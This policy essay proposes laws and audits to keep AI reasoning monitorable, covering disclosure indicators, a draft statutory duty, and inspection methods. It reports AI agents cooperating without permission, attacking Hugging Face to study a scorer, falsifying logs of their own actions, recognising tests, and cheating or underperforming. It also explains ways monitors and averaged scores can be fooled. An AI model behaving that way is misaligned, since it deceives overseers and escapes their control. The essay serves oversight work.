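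An assessor can check a limit on architecture before training starts, when changing course is easiest. But the limit could also block a safer design that nobody has invented yet, and it wouldn't prevent a decline in readable reasoning caused by better text prediction. A softer rule would shift the burden of proof to developers. Davies and Bearman describe a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute in which Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan propose making developers show that a departure from written reasoning has not made a model harder to monitor. The EPA already places this kind of burden on car makers when it suspects a defeat device.

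### Five indicators and how they scored

Davies and Bearman's November 2026 report is probably the most detailed proposal for what developers should disclose. It has one indicator for each of the five conditions that monitoring depends on, and the first indicator has two parts. The scores are out of 25.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The original reasoning text, for qualified outsiders | 22 |
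| | Details of the model's basic design, for the same people | 17 |
| Naturalness | An average rating of how easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 18 |
| Faithfulness | Results from three kinds of test | 19 to 20 |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | 19 |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | 16 |

A language model would assign the naturalness ratings after its developer had calibrated it against human ratings. It would rate only readability, on tasks the model under test had solved.

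Faithfulness needs three tests because a chain of thought can mislead in three ways. The model may have settled on its answer first and made up the reasoning afterward, which tests with hints can detect. The text may only give the model more time to compute, in which case deleting or changing part of it won't affect the answer as it should. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, which researchers test for by rewording the text without changing its meaning and checking whether the model does worse. Developers would report all three results from before and after the later stages of training, so that readers could see whether that training had made the reasoning less faithful.

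For detection, developers would also have to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they run. Uplift compares the performance of monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the uplift for the main cheats was 35 percentage points. Uplift can be low because the reasoning has become useless or because monitoring of actions has improved, so it would be a poor legal minimum on its own.

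Davies and Bearman chose these from 21 candidates found in research papers, developers' disclosures and other sources. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five questions: how much it reveals, whether there is a way to measure it, whether outsiders can verify the result, how easily the developer can collect it, and how readily developers would publish it. They then chose the best candidates for each condition, not the highest scores overall, so uplift is on the list with 16 points, while a count of real incidents in which a model got past its monitor is not, with 18.

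The last two questions matter less for a law than for a voluntary scheme, because a law doesn't depend on developers' willingness. Leaving them out doesn't change the top candidate for any of the five conditions, so the choice also holds up fairly well for a statute. But a drafter should probably add the count of real incidents. Davies and Bearman note that it has precedents in aviation and nuclear power, and they rate it lower partly because developers would resist. The flight recorder rules also showed that records are of little use if nobody learns that something went wrong.

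Pressure on the reasoning text scored only 12, with full marks for how much it reveals but the lowest possible mark for whether outsiders can verify it. An inspector with legal access to training records would be better able to verify it than the outsiders Davies and Bearman had in mind.

The scores are the judgement of a few people. One of the original paper's authors assigned them, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. The scale defines only 1 and 5, so small differences between candidates mean little.

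### What developers disclose now

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three reported uplift in full and the other four indicators in part. A partial mark usually meant the company had tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or released summaries instead of original data.

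Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. This is somewhat optimistic, since no company has fully reported four of the five. Evidence on access is encouraging but limited. Several developers gave METR original chains of thought for a risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind says it may grant such access when an assessment needs it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of its architecture when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could leak accidentally.

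The proposal deliberately prescribes no test. The researchers consulted for it advised specifying the required information and leaving the method open, so that developers could use better tests as they appear. This also gives developers no fixed test to train for, and a company that artificially improved one number might find that it was no longer consistent with the others.

But the authors themselves complain that companies' results cannot be compared. Leaving the method open will keep them from being comparable, as loosely described tests did for early flight recorders. A law could name the indicators and let the regulator choose and change the tests without new legislation. Developers could still publish results from better tests of their own.

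### Putting a number on architecture

A limit on architecture needs a measurement, and opaque serial depth is the leading candidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to calculate it for a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each operation may combine only two numbers, but operations that do not depend on each other count as a single step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and another to add the two sums. In each of the two layers, the units also replace negative results with zero, which takes one step.

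| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Suppose the network runs ten times, starting each run from the previous result. The longest stretch without readable text is still 9 steps if it writes every result as a readable word, but 90 steps if it passes on the raw numbers. A model that stores unreadable numbers in a permanent memory and builds on them later has no fixed limit on the length of this stretch.

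Whether a model met a legal limit on depth would depend heavily on how its steps were counted. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got an upper bound of 11,662 steps by hand, while their automatic calculator gave 14,856. The model would therefore meet a limit of 12,000 steps by the hand count but exceed it by the calculator's. Ratios between models are more stable. The 27B model is 1.33 times as deep as the 12B model by hand and 1.32 times as deep by calculator. A rule should therefore compare a model with a public reference model, using the same method for both.

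Deciding what counts as readable is harder. The paper suggests asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text or data at that point, and whether training pushed that material to resemble human writing. Both questions require judgement, which can greatly change the result. If a developer persuaded a regulator that a software tool could translate the raw numbers in the ten-run example into words, the official depth would fall from 90 to 9 even though the model had not changed.

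A limit on depth would not necessarily keep models small. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the network. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for such a model with 91 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

### Redwood Research's proposal

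Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It asks companies to do three things voluntarily.

AI developers would regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their models, and a third party would verify it. They could report each depth as a multiple of an openly available model's. They could also, or instead, report how much a new design improves a model's performance without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves performance overall. Ideally, they would also disclose whether their AI agents communicate or store memories in numerical form, because some ways of doing this add little depth but still hide a lot.

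Companies would also share their evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, excluding trade secrets.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on risky architectures. The policy would explain how the company identifies them, what evidence would show that one can be monitored safely, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. Companies would also indicate how much they invest in these architectures, for example as a share of their research staff and computing power.

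The proposal's scope is its most useful part for a drafter. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood Research argues for including prototypes on the grounds that public understanding has to keep up with research on new architectures and that a company can abandon a bad design more easily at an early stage.

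Redwood Research's proposal is weaker on verification. It suggests that the third party might not need to see the architecture, which would protect trade secrets, and could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Employees who know the truth are a safeguard, but the third party would still rely on what the company supplied, as Wirecard's auditor did. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could examine the architecture itself.

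### What existing rules require

The European Union comes closest to regulating readable reasoning. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, mentions chains of thought several times.

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to adopt appropriate safety measures. Its examples include emerging techniques "for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" and removing training data that might make the reasoning unfaithful. A signatory can choose other measures instead.

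Measure 7.5 requires each signatory's Model Report to include information that helps the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, understand significant changes in risk. Examples include information relevant to judging whether safety measures work, such as "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans", and a summary of new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning would have trouble defending a report that left out a sharp decline in legibility, but it can comply by reporting the decline.

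Other parts of the Code give outsiders useful access. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must let an adequate number of independent evaluators see the chains of thought of their most capable models, "if available", unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment. They must also have a detailed description of the architecture ready for the AI Office and keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on sale, and keep documents on serious incidents for at least five years. The Code therefore already covers much of Davies and Bearman's first indicator, but the words "if available" mean that signatories need not provide a chain of thought for a model that doesn't produce one.

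Model Reports must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. As TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out, inputs and outputs are what remains when a model stops reasoning in text. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so it may never be due for a model used only inside the company.

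Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties concern how the systems operate and do not require a general-purpose model to reason in readable text.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. A model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring has caused a safety incident under the state laws, but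 not under the federal draft.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's deadline is 72 hours, while California's depends on how serious the incident is.

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to discover such deception. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the developer may notice fewer incidents and so report fewer. A duty to report deception therefore works properly only if developers must also keep the means of detecting it.

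Several federal bills would go further than the state laws. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls would be a reportable incident if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill would also license independent organisations to verify developers' safety claims. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised version with two rival bills. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The other, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally.

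Hashim and colleagues do not describe any provision on readable reasoning. But the SAFE draft bill would let a federal agency require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and that power could probably support a rule on readable reasoning. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

### A first draft of the duty

A short duty that uses the best parts of these proposals might read as follows:

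1. Scope: This duty covers general-purpose AI models that a developer supplies to others or uses only internally, including prototypes.
2. Threshold: It applies to a model that does at least as well, on tests the regulator names, as the best model available to the public six months earlier.
3. Readability: The developer must ensure that an ordinary reader can follow the model's chain of thought.
4. Retention: The developer must keep the chain of thought for six months, or for five years if it relates to a serious incident.
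5. Access: The regulator, and evaluators it approves, may read any chain of thought on request.
6. Review: The regulator must review this duty every two years.

The threshold follows Redwood Research's proposal because the usual alternative, computing power used in training, suits this subject badly. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these thresholds ignore the computing a model does when people use it. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. A threshold based on training could therefore miss the models whose reasoning matters most.

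A fixed compute threshold could also cover too many other models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Code expected it to bind 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. A threshold that moves with the best public models avoids both problems, though someone has to measure capability regularly.

The retention periods match the AI Act's minimum for logs and the Code's rule for incidents. Storage should not be a serious obstacle. A token takes up about four bytes, so a million tasks a day with 32,000 tokens of reasoning each would produce about 23 terabytes in six months. That fits on a few hard drives. Privacy is a stronger objection, because reasoning about a user's request can repeat what the user wrote.

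### How to obey it and defeat it

Suppose a developer wants a faster model and designs one that does most of its reasoning in internal numerical states. Before each answer, the model writes three clear sentences about the question. Copies of the model that work together exchange numerical states and store them in a shared memory.

A developer can obey this whole rule even if nobody can tell how its model reached its answers. The model satisfies paragraph 3 if an ordinary reader can follow every sentence, and the developer meets the remaining requirements by keeping the sentences for six months and showing them to any inspector who asks.

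The draft fails because it regulates a particular kind of text, just as a rule on office email would have missed bankers' WhatsApp messages. The definition of a defeat device works better because it describes an effect. A repaired duty should do the same:

1. Scope: As before, but models that work together count as one model.
2. Threshold: As before, but if a developer spends more than $500 million a year on AI research, the duty applies to all its general-purpose models unless it shows that they fall below the threshold.
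3. Monitorability: A monitor that sees the model's reasoning and actions must be able to detect serious misbehaviour at least as reliably as with a reference model that the regulator names. The regulator may allow a model that fails this test for uses in which other safeguards are sufficient.
4. Architecture: If the model's opaque serial depth is more than 1.5 times that of the reference model, the developer must prove that it meets paragraph 3 before using it for anything except testing.
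5. Training: The developer must declare every reward that depended on the reasoning text, including any applied by mistake. An omission is a breach in itself.
6. Retention: When the model acts as an agent, the developer must keep everything the model feeds back to itself as input, sends to another model or stores in memory. It must keep this in its original form, for the same periods as before. A summary or translation may accompany the original but not replace it.
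7. Access: The regulator and approved evaluators may examine these records, the architecture and the training records without saying in advance which ones they will choose. The developer may delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.
8. Review: The regulator must review the duty every two years. Any permission under paragraph 3 ends at the next review unless the regulator renews it. The duty itself continues, and the reference model changes only at a review.

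The developer in the example now has to keep the model's numerical states. If each state consists of 5,000 two-byte numbers, it takes up 10,000 bytes, about 2,500 times as much as a token of text, so the unreadable channel costs more to store. The developer would also have to declare the model's greater depth and prove that a monitor can still catch misbehaviour.

The reference model has to stay fixed between reviews because standards can otherwise slip a little at a time. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour in the current model, and the law allows that rate to fall by up to five percentage points with each new model. After six releases, the rate could be 65% without the developer breaking the law.

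Permissions expire because exceptions tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone, as the FAA's exemption for older aircraft designs did. The Code's drafters also recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

The spending test in paragraph 2 stops a large developer from escaping the duty by making a model do badly on the capability tests. It is adapted from the original FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Obernolte's office described as applying only to companies that invest heavily in AI research. The $500 million figure and the factor of 1.5 in paragraph 4 are only illustrations. A regulator would need developers' confidential data to set either well.

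Paragraph 3 allows exceptions because more capable models may inevitably be harder to monitor. Without exceptions, the rule could stop development, and legislators would probably repeal it. A developer could also meet the standard by making a model write out more of its reasoning.

The same paragraph is the hardest to enforce. A regulator can measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour only by giving the model opportunities to misbehave. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it does in normal use, just as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

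## Checking compliance and detecting gaming

An inspector checking whether a developer keeps its model's reasoning readable first has to obtain the original reasoning and confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. The inspector must then measure how well a monitor can oversee the model, compare its behaviour in tests and in real use, and investigate any difference. The order matters because a good test result is useless if it comes from a different model or if the developer chose which reasoning the inspector read.

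### Getting the whole record

Developers often show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. For this reason, Guan, Wang and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison of several companies' reasoning models in *Monitoring Monitorability*. An inspector with only summaries would mostly be testing the software that writes them.

The inspector also has to check that nothing is missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such check. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to cooperate without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave METR the messages and, separately, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts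 for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had sent well over 95% of the messages, but many transcripts had small gaps, so METR had slightly more than 90% of the activity. Financial auditors do much the same when they pick delivery notes and look for the matching invoices.

Inspectors should also choose for themselves what to read. At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR later received more, mostly from a simpler search for every agent that had touched the message board, and revised its report substantially after reading them. Inspectors should keep their choice secret, since KPMG's staff improved the files they knew inspectors would open.

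### The same model, at the same settings

A developer can give an inspector the wrong model without being dishonest, because companies keep changing their models after release. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra system card that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested.

Inspectors can use digital fingerprints, like those that protect audit trails, to check that the model they test is the one the company runs. A model is a very large file of numbers, and changing any of them changes the fingerprint. The inspector computes the fingerprint of the tested file and, on an unannounced day, compares it with the fingerprints of the files on the company's servers. Companies often compress a model before putting it into service, which also changes the file, so the inspector should test the compressed version.

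Two copies of the same model file can still behave differently if they run with different settings. Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason, and Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A company that tested its model at the highest setting but sold it mostly at the lowest would report a score that overstates how easy the model is to monitor in normal use. The inspector should test the model with the same settings, standing instructions and tools that customers get.

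The monitor has to match too, and it has to be running. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in its products would have detected the July break-in, but they were not running on the agents responsible, which were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every run in which an Astra model uses tools, both inside the company and in its products. An inspector should ask for a list of everything a company's models are doing, including training and testing, and check how much of it the monitor reads.

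### Scoring a monitor

The most developed way to measure monitorability is a suite of 13 evaluations that OpenAI introduced in December 2025 and runs in 24 environments. The company released part of the suite in April 2026 and promised to publish the results in system cards for as long as it relies on reading the chain of thought.

To grade a monitor, the researchers need to know what the model did, which they establish with three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own opinion to a medical case. If the model's diagnosis changes, the monitor should be able to detect that the opinion influenced it. In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions. If it gets the answer right, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find that solution in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the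 result shows how the model must have behaved. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes, the model must have cheated.

The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a run when the behaviour is present, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag a run when the behaviour is absent.

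| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Weaker | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker monitor's score is only a third lower than the good one's, but it misses four times as many cases, 40 in every 100 compared with 10.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because more familiar measures depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores zero on this measure. Researchers can therefore use the score to compare a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely.

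The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor is practical. Suppose a model does a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. The good monitor in the table catches 90 of those and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so staff would have to check more than 500 alarms for each real case they found. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary work than in their tests, but a regulator should ask separately for the false alarm rate on that work.

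### What a good average can hide

If a model scores 0.90 on 12 evaluations and 0.10 on the thirteenth, its average is still 0.84. OpenAI's own models showed a similar pattern. Most of their results were good, but OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is siding with users to please them.

Concealment can be just as narrow. Guan and colleagues trained one model to avoid mentioning three subjects in its reasoning, including cheating on tests. Its monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, so an average across them would hardly have changed. The effect may have been this small because the subjects seldom came up in training.

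Even a single evaluation's score can hide which kind of error a monitor makes. The weaker monitor in the table misses 40% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent runs. A monitor that missed 5% and wrongly flagged 40% would also score 0.57. A regulator should require both rates for every evaluation, and any minimum score it sets should apply to the worst result as well as the average.

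The scoring is also lenient when a test uses hints. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when a hint points to it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71%, so a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets full marks for spotting the hint. In Guan and colleagues' example, the hint actually caused 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss about a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

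Small samples have caused one false alarm. During the training of a leading model, its score on a test of whether a monitor can detect deliberate underperformance seemed to drop. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to chance. The model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, so the test was grading the monitor on ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether the prompt changed the model's behaviour, and the other 40% to grade the monitor. An inspector who had seen only the initial drop might have accused the company of concealment.

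Researchers who reran parts of the released suite with DeepSeek models found other problems. Hints reliably changed the models' answers on only 3% to 24% of the questions, depending on the question set. These usable questions differed between models, so two models' scores are based on partly different questions. Some of the "impossible" programming tasks also had honest solutions. One task had a limit of 96 characters, and a model solved it honestly in 93. In one group of tasks, all 14 passing runs were honest, but the suite would have counted them all as cheating.

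For a regulator, the critics' most important objection is that only the outcome-property tests measure misbehaviour. A model that mentions a hint may be less likely to disclose sabotage. Guan and colleagues also used only OpenAI's models as monitors, and these may interpret other OpenAI models better than they interpret a competitor's.

Other developers' 2026 figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and it could control that reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro could at the same length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview when researchers used the most effective prompt. Anthropic also keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits,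 but less in its more powerful models.

### Models that recognise a test

All these scores come from tests, and a model may be able to recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by monitoring the steering wheel. A language model has to rely on vaguer clues, such as an overly tidy scenario or an overly convenient chance to misbehave. Unlike Volkswagen's test detection, evaluation awareness doesn't have to be programmed, because models learn from text that includes a great deal about how people test AI.

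It is common in the latest models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, according to the news site Forkast.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm by itself, just as a car may have steering sensors for legitimate reasons. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Astra's system card, using "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in ways that undermine the result. A rule should target oversight gaming.

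Evaluators usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, so they will probably miss it when the model doesn't write it down. A company whose models became less readable could therefore report that evaluation awareness had fallen even if it hadn't. An inspector should never accept a figure for evaluation awareness without one for readability, or the reverse.

One of OpenAI's most impressive results shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. The company built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in products, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised the kind of situation OpenAI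 would be watching for. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

More realistic tests help. The UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding tasks and asked four models from 2025 to distinguish them from records of real use. The models did little better than chance. Newer models might be better at telling them apart, so inspectors will have to keep replacing their tests and keep the new ones private.

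### What real use can and cannot show

Road tests caught cars that laboratory tests had missed, and the equivalent for AI is to examine the work people actually give a model. OpenAI came close to this with a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. It found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

This is good evidence, because real tasks give a model few signs that it is in a test. But the number of flags depends on both the model and the monitor. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, the flags would fall by a third even if the two models behaved identically. OpenAI's monitor reads actions as well as reasoning, so any real drop in the share it catches is probably smaller. The company could settle the question by having people read a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag.

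Reading a random sample is the best way to find common problems. If an inspector reads 3,000 runs and finds no misbehaviour, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000. After 54,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 in 18,000, but a service that handles ten million runs a day could still have more than 500 cases in that time. These limits assume that the inspector notices every case. An inspector who notices only 60% of cases can rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,800 after the same 54,000 runs.

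Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, serious acts. It also works badly for groups of agents, because each transcript can look harmless when the damage comes from what the agents do together. Transcripts of real use also contain customers' private information. A monitor that runs inside the company and passes on only suspicious cases would protect most of that information, but the inspector would then depend on the monitor.

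### Investigating a gap

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 test out of 1,000 and in 1 real task out of 100. It may be recognising the tests, or the real tasks may be longer, harder or more confusing. To find the cause, the inspector can change one condition at a time, as California's regulators did with Volkswagen's cars. If tests built from real tasks produce the higher rate, the original tests were too easy. If the rate falls when the model is told that someone is watching, the gap is probably due to oversight.

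The inspector can also question the model. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor both the new reasoning and the new answer. It reports that this generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the answers, so an inspector should insist on seeing the reasoning behind a denial.

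Sometimes the cause is in training. After OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, it investigated the effects and let outsiders examine the evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. A regulator could reasonably use the same process, in which the developer explains the gap and someone with no stake in the answer decides how much of the explanation to believe.

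### The Hugging Face investigation

The July break-in shows how useful readable reasoning is after something has gone wrong. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying it. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

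Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers to any of the exercises. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their reasoning showed why they attacked, but from their actions alone they would have looked as if they were trying to steal the answers.

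Knowing the motive changes the remedy, just as learning what a crew believed from a cockpit recording does. Here, protecting the answer keys better would have helped little, but removing the impossible exercises might have prevented much of the problem.

The investigators also found that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the log showed one command when the computer had run another. These were small, obvious trials, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. METR could not rule out subtler cases. Because agents can falsify the record of their actions, an inspector should compare it with their reasoning and with logs they cannot access. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly hiding things from a scorer they had imagined.

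Some researchers argue that ordinary monitoring of computer systems would have given a clearer warning than reading the agents' reasoning. The timeline partly supports them. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation the next day. OpenAI then restarted the experiments on 7 July, and the attack followed. But an outage can alert a company to a problem without showing what the agents were trying to do.

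METR discloses several limits on its work. OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It also limited the report to 30 original excerpts of reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes.

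A more basic problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the agents' point of view, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

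Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* were harsher. They praised the investigators but called the scope far too narrow, and one asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in crash investigations. The complaint is fair, because the public still has to rely on OpenAI's own statements on the wider questions. The account of what the agents were thinking is probably sound, since it rests on messages and transcripts that support each other.

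### The case for audits

So far, developers have decided who may inspect their models and what inspectors may see. In early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gave METR access to their internal models and those models' reasoning. But Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR also placed a tester inside Anthropic, who found several weaknesses that a model could exploit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. For its study of realistic tests, the UK AI Security Institute had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, and it ran out of time to finish testing Astra.

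The dispute over Astra's architecture led Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, to argue that audits should be a legal institution. He compared the dispute to people arguing on social media about every listed company's finances because nobody had audited the accounts. Ball wants independent experts to examine developers' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

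The comparison works well for facts. An auditor could have checked within days whether Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, without publishing the design. The same goes for whether the developer had graded the reasoning text, kept complete records and tested the model it sells. The comparison works less well for judgements, because accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether accounts are fair, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a model is monitorable enough. Until there is one, auditors should certify the facts, publish the test results and leave the conclusion to the regulator.

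Developers' main objection is secrecy. An auditor could leak details of how a model works or lose them to hackers. In 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Competitors could also use the original reasoning to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Auditors can avoid most of these risks by working on the company's premises and taking no copies, as METR did at OpenAI, so secrecy is a good reason to restrict access to the reasoning but a poor reason to deny it to everyone.

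An auditor's independence is harder to secure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing and needed the company's invitation to investigate. It admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A law could remove this pressure by letting the regulator appoint the auditor and pay for the work with a levy on developers. The board that inspects US financial auditors already gets most of its money from a similar levy on listed companies and brokers.

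There may also be too few people who can do the work. Three researchers needed six days and an enormous amount of computing for a narrow inquiry into one week of activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, by METR's own estimate, a full investigation could take weeks or months. Funding is coming in, with METR raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the people with the right skills mostly work for the developers or hope to, and KPMG got its inspection lists through people with similar ties to the firm. Auditors can at least use a model from a different company to read the transcripts, so that the model doing the checking isn't related to the one under investigation.

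### Protecting people who report

An inspector would find little evidence if staff had trained a model on the inspector's tests or changed its settings just before a visit. The engineers who did it or saw it done are the most likely to know. KPMG's scheme ended when a partner reported it, not through an inspection.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data might know that a test result was false and have no protection under this law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and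 it protects contractors as well as employees.

Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the practice after the terms became public. The SEC bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to it.

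A ninth paragraph in the draft duty could combine these protections. It would cover anyone who works on a model, including contractors, and would let them show the regulator confidential records such as training logs and original reasoning. It would protect them if they reasonably believed that a developer had broken the duty. They would not have to show that anyone was in danger, because a false monitorability score does no visible harm on the day someone reports it.

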